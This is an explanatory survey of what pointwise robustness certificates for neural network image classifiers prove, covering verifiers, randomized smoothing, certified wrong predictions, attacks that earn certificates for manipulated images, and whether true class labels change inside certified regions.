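# What pointwise robustness certificates imply about a neural network's behavior on its whole input distribution

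## What a robustness certificate says about one input

A pointwise robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same prediction everywhere in a small region around one input. Researchers began to look for such proofs because someone who knows an image classifier can usually change the label it assigns to a photograph with an alteration too slight for a person to notice. The result is called an adversarial example. Testing a network against known attacks shows only that those attacks failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed such tests. A certificate guarantees that no attack within the region can change the prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

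Each certificate covers one input, but the people who commission certificates want to know about the network as a whole. The usual procedure is to attempt a certificate at each image in a test set and report the share of successes. One benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* rests on attempts at 10,000 test images for each of six networks. Even a high share of successes does not guarantee that a network is safe on images in general. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that designers would like to know about the region around every relevant input, but no formal description of the relevant inputs exists. Designers therefore "estimate" the answer from a test set, with no guarantee for the regions around inputs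 outside it. What the share of successes implies about the whole network depends first on what a single certificate proves.

### Inputs, distances and local robustness

An image classifier takes an image as a list x of n numbers. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, n is 3,072 because each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. These values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network f maps x to one score per class, and its prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score. The input distribution is the probability distribution that produces pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label, and a test set is a sample from it.

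Defining a "small region" requires a measure of distance, and two measures dominate the field. The first, called the largest-change measure below, is the largest change to any single number in the list, written ‖x′ − x‖∞. With brightness in 255 steps, a radius of 2/255 lets all 3,072 values change by up to two steps at once. The second is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within a given Euclidean distance, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a Euclidean distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8.

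A certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing how distance is measured. Suppose an input has n values. A Euclidean ball of radius r around it contains every input in which each value changes by at most r/√n, but this does not hold for any larger limit. A full-sized ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so a Euclidean certificate of radius 0.5 covers simultaneous changes to all of them of only about 0.0013 each, a third of one brightness step.

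With a measure and a radius ε fixed, local robustness at x is the following property, in the form that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use:

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(x′) = F(x).

A pointwise certificate is a proof of this statement for one x, one measure and one ε. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof holds.

### A certificate worked by hand

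For example, a classifier might take a pair of numbers (a, b) and compute the score 2a − b. It predicts class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. At the point (0.6, 0.3), the score is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so it predicts A.

Now let both values move by up to ε. The worst an attacker can do is to lower a by ε, which costs the score 2ε, and to raise b by ε, which costs another ε. No point of the region can have a score below

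0.9 − 3ε,

and this stays positive as long as ε is below 0.9/3 = 0.3. The certified radius in the largest-change measure is 0.3. It cannot be larger, because the point (0.3, 0.6) lies at exactly that distance and has score zero. One line of arithmetic has settled the prediction at infinitely many points without evaluating the classifier at any of them.

The Euclidean radius is different. The attacker's best move is now perpendicular to the line 2a = b, reaching it at (0.24, 0.48). The distance to the line is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (2, −1), which is 0.9/√5, or about 0.40.

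### How verifiers handle networks

For a real network, the margin over a rival class is likewise the predicted class's score minus the rival's. If the smallest margin anywhere in the region is positive for every rival, the prediction cannot change there. This minimum is hard to find because a network is not linear. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and a unit may do the first in one part of the region and the second in another.

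Exact search checks these cases one by one. Once the on or off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and minimising it is a standard problem. But k units that can switch inside the region allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey, *SoK*, that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Solvers for logical constraints and for mixed-integer programs search more efficiently but still run out of time on large networks.

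Bound propagation trades exactness for speed. The simplest version starts with an interval for each input value, computes an interval for each unit in the first layer, and repeats this layer by layer up to the scores. On the score 2a − b this gives 0.9 − 3ε again, but the bound can become looser when the network has another layer. Suppose a network first computes 3a and a + b in two ReLU units (both positive near our point, so the ReLUs change nothing) and then subtracts the second from the first. The result is still 2a − b, but the intervals are now 1.8 ± 3ε for the first unit and 0.9 ± 2ε for the second, so the guaranteed lower bound on the difference is 0.9 − 5ε. The certified radius shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18 because the bound allows a to be low in the first unit and high in the second, which is impossible for any single input. Tighter methods pass along linear expressions in a and b instead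 of intervals, so that the shared a cancels.

A verifier, a procedure that issues certificates, is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier says it does. It is complete if it certifies every robust input. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete. On this small network, the prediction is constant at ε = 0.25, but the method cannot prove it. An attack program that declares an input robust whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete but unsound, because failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists.

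Branch-and-bound combines exact search with bound propagation. The verifier first computes a bound that is quick to compute. If that bound is inconclusive, the verifier picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It bounds each case and keeps splitting until every branch is settled or time runs out. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 again used this method, running on graphics processors.

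In this literature, soundness is defined for the network as a function on real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed versions' outputs. So even for one input, a certificate describes the deployed network only as far as that network matches the real-number model.

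### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, which is why it was the first method to reach full-sized ImageNet photographs. It builds a new, smoothed classifier from the original network. To classify x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the network on the result, repeats this with fresh noise, and returns the most common prediction. In the ideal version, with infinitely many repetitions, it returns the class that the network is most likely to predict on a noisy copy of x.

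Let p₁ be the probability of that top class and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within the Euclidean radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two classes p₂ is 1 − p₁, and the formula shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). For σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, that is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

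Moving x by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks that give the top class probability p₁ at x, the one whose probability falls most under this shift is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ). With two classes, the top class is certain to keep its majority if this value exceeds one half, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). Because the worst case is linear, the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) equals the true distance to the boundary for linear classifiers. For 2a − b at (0.6, 0.3), it is 0.40 for any choice of σ.

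The theorem is certain, but a certificate based on it can be wrong because it depends on p₁, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate p₁ by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then count how often the network predicts that class on 100,000 fresh copies. From this count they compute a lower confidence bound on p₁, which they put into the formula, with one minus the bound in place of p₂. An unlucky draw of noise can make the top class look more dominant than it is, and then the stated radius may be too large. In their experiments, the chance of this was at most 0.1% for each input. That chance comes from the noise drawn during certification, not from the selection of test images, and its effect over a whole test set has to be calculated separately.

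Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, they justify a p₁ of only about 0.99993, which caps R at roughly 3.8σ. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network run without noise. In practice, the vote is taken over a finite sample, so the classifier may abstain when the counts are too close to identify the winning class. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

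### Certified, refuted or undecided

A network either is or isn't locally robust at x within ε, but a verifier can end in three ways. It may prove robustness, refute it by finding a point x′ inside the region with a different prediction (a counterexample), or stop with neither result because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. Smoothing can end only in the first or third way, because a failed attempt produces no counterexample.

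Li and colleagues point out that a certificate can be missing because the input is fragile or because the method is loose, so an undecided case is not necessarily a failure of the network. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, from a benchmark with 10,000 images per network and up to 1,000 seconds for each image. The verifier certified 66.04% of the images for the smaller network and ran out of time on 6.58%. For the wider network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the smaller network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from these runs which network is more robust, even though the smaller one has the higher certified score.

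Refutations are also easier for third parties to check than certificates. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, as the competition's organisers did in 2026, but a verdict of "proven" usually depends on the verifier's code alone. Eight of the thirteen tools that year returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case and an established rival had 94. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that independent software can check.

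### Which inputs the proof covers

The formula for local robustness fixes the input x and quantifies over every altered input x′. Global robustness lets both x and x′ vary, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as the essential difference between the two properties. Certificates at 10,000 images each apply to a single image, and no number of them proves that the network is robust at every x. No useful classifier is robust at every x, because some inputs always lie next to a class boundary.

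The formula also doesn't contain the true label. Its right-hand side is F(x), the network's own prediction. Some papers use the true label instead. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) requires the network to assign x's true label, y₀, to every point in the region. This condition requires both that the prediction is constant and that it equals y₀. Checking the second part requires the true label, which engineers have when they evaluate a network on labelled test images but not when they certify predictions on new inputs during use. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) calls these two settings offline and online certification.

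A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and the prediction at the center may itself be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore object to the common description of a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the worked example, the radius of 0.3 was calculated from the weights 2 and −1 and the point (0.6, 0.3), so it would be the same if the point's true class were B.

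## Certified predictions that are wrong

If the point in the worked example belongs to class B, its certificate is still valid, but its prediction is wrong. An input is robustly wrong when the network misclassifies it and gives the same prediction throughout the certified region. The certificate then proves that the network makes the same mistake everywhere in the region, at least where the true label stays the same.

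### Four kinds of test input

Suppose someone tests a classifier on 1,000 labelled inputs and attempts a certificate for each at one fixed radius. These invented results show the possible combinations:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The accuracy is 800/1,000, or 80%. The certified share is 650/1,000, or 65%. Certified robust accuracy counts only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, so it is 600/1,000, or 60%. Deciding whether to trust a certified prediction requires a fourth figure, the share of certified predictions that are wrong, which is 50/650, or about 7.7%.

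Accuracy and certified robust accuracy don't determine that fourth figure. They fix the top row of the table, but the verifier might have certified all 200 of the misclassified inputs or none of them. If a paper reports only 80% and 60%, the share of certified predictions that are wrong could be anywhere from zero to 200/800, or 25%. The paper also has to report the certified share.

Some recent work does report the share of certified predictions that are right. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calls this conditional certified accuracy (600/650, or 92.3%, in the example above) and distinguishes it from absolute certified accuracy (the 60% above). A method can certify few predictions and still be accurate on them. In that paper's experiments with networks that predict an angle, the new method certified only 5% of the data at the largest radius, but those predictions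 were off by 1.94 degrees on average.

In the invented table, the verifier certifies 75% of the right predictions and 25% of the wrong ones, so a certificate is some evidence that the answer is right. The definition of local robustness doesn't guarantee this. Whether it holds depends on the network and the set of inputs, and measuring it requires labels.

### Classifiers at the extremes

A network that ignores its input and always answers "cat" is locally robust at every input, at every radius and under every distance measure. Interval propagation can prove this because the network's margin over each other class is the same for all inputs. The CIFAR-10 test set has equally many images from each of its ten classes, so all of the network's predictions on it are certified but 90% of them are wrong. Its certified robust accuracy is therefore 10% at any radius.

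Randomized smoothing also certifies the constant classifier. The classifier labels every noisy copy of an input "cat", so the radius reaches its cap of about 3.8σ. More noise doesn't change its predictions, so raising σ increases the radius without limit. Cullen and colleagues use a variant whose top class has probability 0.75 at every input. The smoothing formula then gives a radius of 0.67σ everywhere, so the certificate contains no information about the input.

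The opposite extreme is a program that stores the test images. It returns the correct label for an exact match and a wrong label if even one value differs. Its accuracy on the test set is 100%, but no sound verifier can certify it anywhere. Test accuracy and certified robustness therefore don't imply each other.

This holds for realistic networks too. If we shuffle the names of any classifier's classes so that each class gets another's name, its predictions stay constant wherever they were constant before, so every certificate keeps its radius. But every prediction that was right is now wrong. In the invented table, all 650 certificates would remain, and at least 600 of them would now be for wrong predictions. We therefore can't tell the original classifier from the shuffled one using the certificates alone.

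### Labels in testing and in use

Researchers make that distinction using the test set's labels. Cohen and colleagues define certified test set accuracy at radius r as the fraction of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a prediction certified to at least r. Requiring the prediction to be right removes the 50 robustly wrong inputs from the count. Their certification procedure doesn't use labels, so the evaluator compares the predictions with the true labels afterwards.

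That step is impossible when the classifier is in use, because the true label is unknown. *RRISE* (2026) describes a method designed for this setting. Instead of running the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each input, the method uses a second network to predict what share of the vote the top class would receive. It subtracts a margin of error, calibrated beforehand on sample inputs, and puts the result into the smoothing formula. If the resulting radius is positive, then with a stated probability the second network's answer matches the smoothed classifier's, and the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the radius. This guarantees that the two models agree, but not that their answer matches the true label.

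An operator who receives a certified prediction can still estimate the probability that it is correct. From the invented table, the estimate is 92.3%, subject to sampling error. It comes from the labelled test data, and the certificate only determines which column of the table applies. The estimate also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, which is not true when an attacker chooses the new inputs.

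### Telling clean inputs from manipulated ones

Cullen and colleagues use this point to argue against treating certificates as a security measure. If the certified input is clean and correctly classified, the nearest input with a different prediction may be an adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the input, that neighbor may be the clean original or another altered input with a different wrong class. The certificate looks the same in all these cases, so it does not show whether anyone has tampered with the input. They object to the usual description because they think it is correct only when the evaluator knows the true class, as in many academic papers.

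Suppose the two-number classifier from the worked example receives the point (0.5, 0.4), which belongs to class A. The score 2a − b is 0.6, so the classifier predicts A with a certified radius of 0.2 in the largest-change measure. An attacker then moves the point to (0.2, 0.7), where the score is −0.3, the prediction is B, and the certified radius is 0.1. Someone who sees only the second point learns that the classifier predicts B everywhere within 0.1 of it, but can't tell from this that the point started 0.3 away with a different label.

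The distance of 0.3 in this example is the smallest possible. Two certified regions with different predictions cannot overlap, so an attacker who wants a wrong label with a certificate must move the input by at least the sum of the two radii. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ε, and the input that arrives has a certificate of radius ε. Then the original input lies within the certified region, so any manipulation did not change the prediction.

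Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is constant against an attacker with a known limit. They object that the prediction may have been wrong before any attack, and that real attackers need not respect the limit. A certificate's practical value therefore depends largely on whether ε describes what attackers can do. Researchers limit the distance because small changes are hard to see, but some large changes are also hard to see. For example, a Euclidean distance of 4 is several times the radius that smoothing usually certifies on ImageNet, but when spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, it changes each value by less than three brightness steps out of 255.

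### Certificates for manipulated images

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, tested whether images altered in this way could receive certificates for wrong labels. They allowed changes larger than the certified radius, while penalising alterations that a viewer would notice. Against smoothed classifiers, the less restricted version of their attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier had not abstained. The mean certified radii were as follows:

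| Images | Noise σ | Natural images | Manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the manipulated images had a larger average radius than the natural ones at every noise level, so trusting inputs with large radii would have favored the manipulated images. On ImageNet, the two averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level, and the manipulated images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher levels. Part of that gap may reflect a less thorough attack on ImageNet. Ghiasi and colleagues tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only ten of the 999 on ImageNet, because trying them all would have taken too much computation.

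The problem also affects networks certified without smoothing. The same team attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification with CROWN-IBP, a method based on bound propagation, at a radius of 8/255 in the largest-change measure. On average across eight large networks, about 29% of natural images received correct, certified predictions, while about 33% of manipulated images received wrong predictions that were still certified.

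Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether such large changes were necessary. For each combination of model and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet photographs that the smoothed model classified and certified correctly, and limited the total change to Euclidean distances between 2 and 10. In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The 2020 attack needed a change of 13.28 to produce a wrong label with a radius of 1.14, whereas the new attack produced one with a radius of 1.23 using a change of 4.

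A smoothed classifier can also be confident when it is wrong. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per certificate. At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of those copies gives the largest possible radius, 1.23. If the manipulated photograph was certified at that noise level, its radius of 1.23 means that every copy received the same wrong label.

The most informative success rates come from the harder version of the test, in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and succeeds only if the model certifies that class. Against a group of three networks voting together at σ = 0.25, the new attack succeeded on more than 80% of images and the 2020 attack on little more than 20%. Both rates fell at higher noise levels. When any wrong class would do, the new attack reached about 100% against the same group, but that measure counts every image the model fails to certify as its original class,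 so it can include abstentions as well as certified mistakes. The strongest defense tested, DensePure, removes noise with a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) before classifying. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, the attack succeeded on between 30% and 100% of images when any wrong class counted, depending on how much the attack could change each image.

Both teams point out that the certificates were valid, because each manipulated image lay at the center of a region with a constant prediction. Both teams also started from photographs with known labels and assumed that their alterations did not change the subject of the picture.

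### What a missing certificate reveals

Certificates are still useful for screening inputs despite these attacks. If an attacker changes the prediction by altering an input by at most ε, the original input lies within ε of the altered one and has a different prediction. The altered input is therefore not locally robust at radius ε, and no sound verifier will certify it at that radius. An operator who rejects every uncertified input will catch every attack of this kind. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) was an early proposal of this use. It computes bounds with the true class during training and evaluation, and with the predicted class during deployment. This check has "zero false negatives", though it may also flag harmless inputs.

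In the invented table, such a rule rejects 350 of the 1,000 clean inputs, including 200 that the network classified correctly. It also accepts the 50 robustly wrong inputs, because no attacker was involved in those mistakes. Cullen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, arguing that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information that a certification method currently gives a user who has to act on it.

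In experiments by Vo and colleagues, an attack tried to push images into a chosen class against a single smoothed network at σ = 0.5. The classifier abstained on 84% of these images when changes were limited to a distance of 2, and on 45% when the limit was 10. Abstaining prevents a wrong answer, but it also lets an attacker put the classifier out of service, and Vo and colleagues count these cases as successful denial-of-service attacks.

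In response to the objection that partial protection is still better than none, Cullen and colleagues argue that a weak guarantee could leave a system worse off, because users who take "certified" to mean "secure" may neglect other safeguards. They offer no data on how users of certificates behave to support this prediction, but they call for research on how the wording of such guarantees affects what users expect.

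### How often certified predictions are right

When no attacker alters the input, stable predictions tend to be right more often. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated how far images must move before a network's prediction changes, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel value. For a standard network, the median distance was 8.91 × 10⁻⁴ for correctly classified images and 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ for misclassified ones. A randomly chosen correctly classified image has a larger estimated distance than a randomly chosen misclassified one about 83% of the time. These distances are estimates from a fast search for label changes, not certificates.

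Networks that receive certificates have usually been trained to be robust, and this training can make their mistakes more stable too. In the same experiments, Yan and Weng also trained the network on adversarially altered images. The median distance rose to 33.38 × 10⁻⁴ for correct predictions and to 4.91 × 10⁻⁴ for mistakes. At a radius of 4 × 10⁻⁴, fewer than half of the mistakes were stable before this training and more than half were stable after it. The 83% figure hardly changed, so stability was no better a sign of correctness than before.

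Cullen and colleagues call the idea that manipulated inputs have smaller certified radii a heuristic without theoretical support, and it fails in the CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues. Stability is evidence of correctness on ordinary images because nobody has selected them for being both stable and misclassified, but an attacker can select images that are both.

Research on patch attacks provides a full four-way count on ordinary images. In these attacks, someone replaces the pixels in one small square of the image, as a sticker on a road sign might. Those pixels can take any value, so defenses usually use masks instead of distances. The defender prepares a set of masks so that every possible patch is completely covered by at least one. The network then classifies the image once under each mask, and the image passes if every masked copy gets the same label as the full image.

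Passing certifies that no patch of the given size can change an image's prediction without triggering a warning. If someone adds a patch that changes the prediction, one of the masks hides the whole patch. That masked copy is identical to a masked copy of the original image, so it still gets the old label. This label disagrees with the new prediction for the full image, and the system issues a warning. Like a certified radius, the certificate does not depend on the true label.

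Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, ran this check on clean ImageNet photographs, with patches covering 2% of the image:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 69.3% | 13.2% | 82.5% |
| Wrong | 6.6% | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.9% | 24.1% | 100% |

Of the predictions that passed, 91.3% were right, compared with 82.5% of all predictions, so a pass is evidence of correctness here. But about 3,300 of the network's 8,751 mistakes also passed. These rates are for one network, one patch size and one collection of images, so they can't be applied to certificates based on distance.

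Whether these mistakes appear in the results depends on how a certificate is defined. Two earlier methods, ViP and PatchCensor, require the masked copies to agree with the network's own prediction, and by that standard all 3,300 mistakes count as certified. Other methods require the masked copies to agree with the true label, and only one of the 8,751 misclassified images met that condition. The network and masks are the same in both cases, but the second definition needs true labels, so it cannot certify predictions on unlabeled inputs.

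Defenders can reduce the number of wrong predictions that pass, but fewer correct predictions pass too. Zhou and colleagues also flagged images for which any masked copy received a low confidence score. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy on the images that passed rose to 97.5%, while the share of all images that passed and were classified correctly fell from 69.3% to 42.4%. With a threshold of 0.9, the accuracy was 98.6% and that share was 13.7%.

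### Certificates for images that may already carry a patch

In use, an image may already contain a patch when it arrives. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, addresses this case. The goal is to recover the clean image's label and certify it. The reasoning resembles the argument about attackers limited to ε. If an image has one patch, the clean original differs from it only within one patch-sized square. A proof that no single patch can change the returned label therefore covers the original too, so both images get the same label.

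Earlier masking methods could not certify predictions for images on which an attack had worked. They issue a certificate only if the masked copies agree with the prediction for the full image. When a patch has changed that prediction, a copy that hides the patch gets the old label back and so disagrees. For such images, MRCert looks for one mask under which the label stays the same when further masks cover other parts of the image, and it returns that label. It issues a certificate if the label also stays the same under every combination of three further masks.

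To test MRCert, the group attacked 500 random ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the photographs that the underlying network misclassified after the attack. PatchCURE, the earlier masking method used for comparison, certified none of them. With patches 32 pixels wide, MRCert's rate fell to 24.8%. On ImageNette, an easier dataset with ten classes, its rate was 88.1% with 16-pixel patches.

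These certificates come closer than the others to guaranteeing a correct answer, but only because of two assumptions. The first is that every incoming image is either clean or a clean image with one patch of limited size. The second is that the network classifies the clean image correctly. MRCert labels 81.3% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, so the second assumption fails for nearly one in five, and the operator cannot tell which ones from the certificate. Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that when a less accurate rival method misclassifies a clean image, a patched version can receive a certificate for the same wrong label. All three of their measures of certification count only images with the correct label, so they do not show how often MRCert certifies a wrong one.

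## Perturbations that change the true label

A certificate can be valid, and the prediction at its center correct, even though the classifier mislabels other points in the certified region. Suppose that in the worked example a point belongs to class A whenever a is larger than b, and to class B otherwise. The point (0.6, 0.3) then belongs to A, the classifier predicts A, and the certified radius is 0.3 in the largest-change measure. The point (0.42, 0.5) is 0.2 away and belongs to B, but its score, 2a − b, is 0.34, so the classifier still predicts A, as the certificate guarantees. The true boundary is 0.15 from the center, and the certificate guarantees the wrong label for every point in the region beyond that boundary.

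### Two definitions of robustness

Whether this classifier counts as robust at (0.6, 0.3) depends on the definition. Let c(x) be the true label of x. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compared two conditions. Constant-in-the-ball robustness requires every point of the region to receive the label of its center:

for every z: if ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(z) = c(x).

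Exact-in-the-ball robustness requires every point to receive its own true label:

for every z: if ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(z) = c(z).

Under either definition, the robust risk is the probability that an input drawn from the distribution violates the condition. At (0.6, 0.3) with ε = 0.2, the classifier meets the first condition and violates the second.

A certificate and a correct prediction at the center together establish the first condition. They establish the second only if c(z) = c(x) throughout the region, meaning that no true class boundary passes through it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call this premise "truth proximity" in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. When it holds, the two conditions are identical.

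Without that premise, neither kind of robustness implies the other. The worked example is constant-in-the-ball robust but not exact-in-the-ball robust. For the reverse case, Gourdeau and colleagues label strings of bits by whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones, and measure distance by the number of flipped bits. Flipping a bit in one of those positions changes the true label, so a classifier that labels every string correctly has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero and a constant-in-the-ball risk of one.

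Diochnos and colleagues give a simple problem in which changing a classifier's answer takes far more changes to the input than causing an error. The inputs are random strings of bits, and a rule answers "yes" only if all the bits on its list are 1. Suppose the classifier's list has 100 bits and the true rule's list has four. The classifier answers "no" to almost every string, and an attacker needs to flip about 50 bits on average to change that answer. But the attacker can also cause an error by setting the true rule's four bits to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier almost always still answers "no". By their bound, causing an error takes at most five flips on average.

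Researchers mostly use the constant-in-the-ball definition because they can apply it with only one true label per test input. To apply the exact-in-the-ball definition, they would need the true label of every point in the region around each input, which no test set supplies.

### Digits that change class inside a certified region

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, checked the premise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 gray pixels. They took a network that other researchers had trained for certification. For 87% of the test images, it provably assigns the correct digit to every image within 0.4 in the largest-change measure. That radius lets every pixel change by 102 of the 255 brightness steps. (At a radius of 0.5, one uniformly gray image would lie in the region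 around every digit, so no classifier could be constant-in-the-ball robust on two different digits.)

The team then looked for images inside such regions that people would read as a different digit. An automated search rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, chose one, and moved the original image's pixels toward it as far as the limit allowed. One team member also altered 50 random test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

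Forty people supplied the labels. Each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label and that label differed from the original. Carelessness can't explain the changes, because all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The success rates were as follows:

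| Alteration | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

With perturbations of up to 0.4, a person could turn most digits into another digit. With a limit of 0.3, about three quarters of the attempts failed, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that no perturbation within the limit would change the digit.

On the 100 images that the search had altered at radius 0.4, the certified network kept the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. These agreement rates mainly reflect how often the alterations changed the digit, which happened in 37% of the search's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network was wrong on those images because it kept its prediction constant, as it was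 certified to do. If we take the human labels as the truth, its exact-in-the-ball robust accuracy at radius 0.4 is around 12% at best, subject to the sampling error of 50 images, although its constant-in-the-ball robust accuracy on the test set is provably 87%.

A network with no robustness training did better on the images whose digit had changed. It gave the new label to 33% of them at radius 0.3 and 51% at radius 0.4, whereas a network trained on adversarial examples of size 0.3 did so for 0% and 16%. These percentages come from small numbers of images, but across a series of networks the team also found that training against larger changes made the networks agree with people less often on the altered digits.

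Test accuracy does not reveal this problem. Tramèr and colleagues show why with an artificial task. One number in the input is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. A second number is +1 or −1. Its sign is almost unrelated to the class in general, but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up data that researchers collect. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on the collected data and robust up to a radius of 0.99, even though moving the first number by more than ½ can change the true class. MNIST digits are similarly clean because they are centered and straightened, so the test set contains nothing like the altered images.

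The study also shows why people have to label the altered images. Most of the automated alterations didn't produce the new digit they were meant to. A follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), found that the earlier algorithm didn't determine the labels of its images correctly, and used human labels instead.

### Distances between classes in common datasets

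A radius of 0.4 is much larger than the radii usually certified for CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 2/255 or 8/255 (about 0.008 or 0.031). Changes that small seem unable to turn a cat into a dog. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, provide the measurements behind this objection. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, again by the largest change to any value. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset:

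| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

They first excluded a few images that would have undermined the result. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 examples: a pair of duplicates with different labels and one very noisy image. They also removed three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

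Every distance in the table is more than twice the usual radius, so regions of that radius around images of different classes don't overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be both perfectly accurate and robust at that radius. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearest member. An input that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays correct. The training methods must therefore be why networks lose accuracy in robust training on these datasets.

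Yang and colleagues point out that they measured only samples, although their theorem is about whole distributions. Some images of different classes may lie closer together than the measurements show but be too rare to appear in the data. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) nevertheless generalizes from the measurements, using as a premise for reliability claims that any two data points with different true labels in real-world image datasets are at least 2r apart, with r larger than the usual radius.

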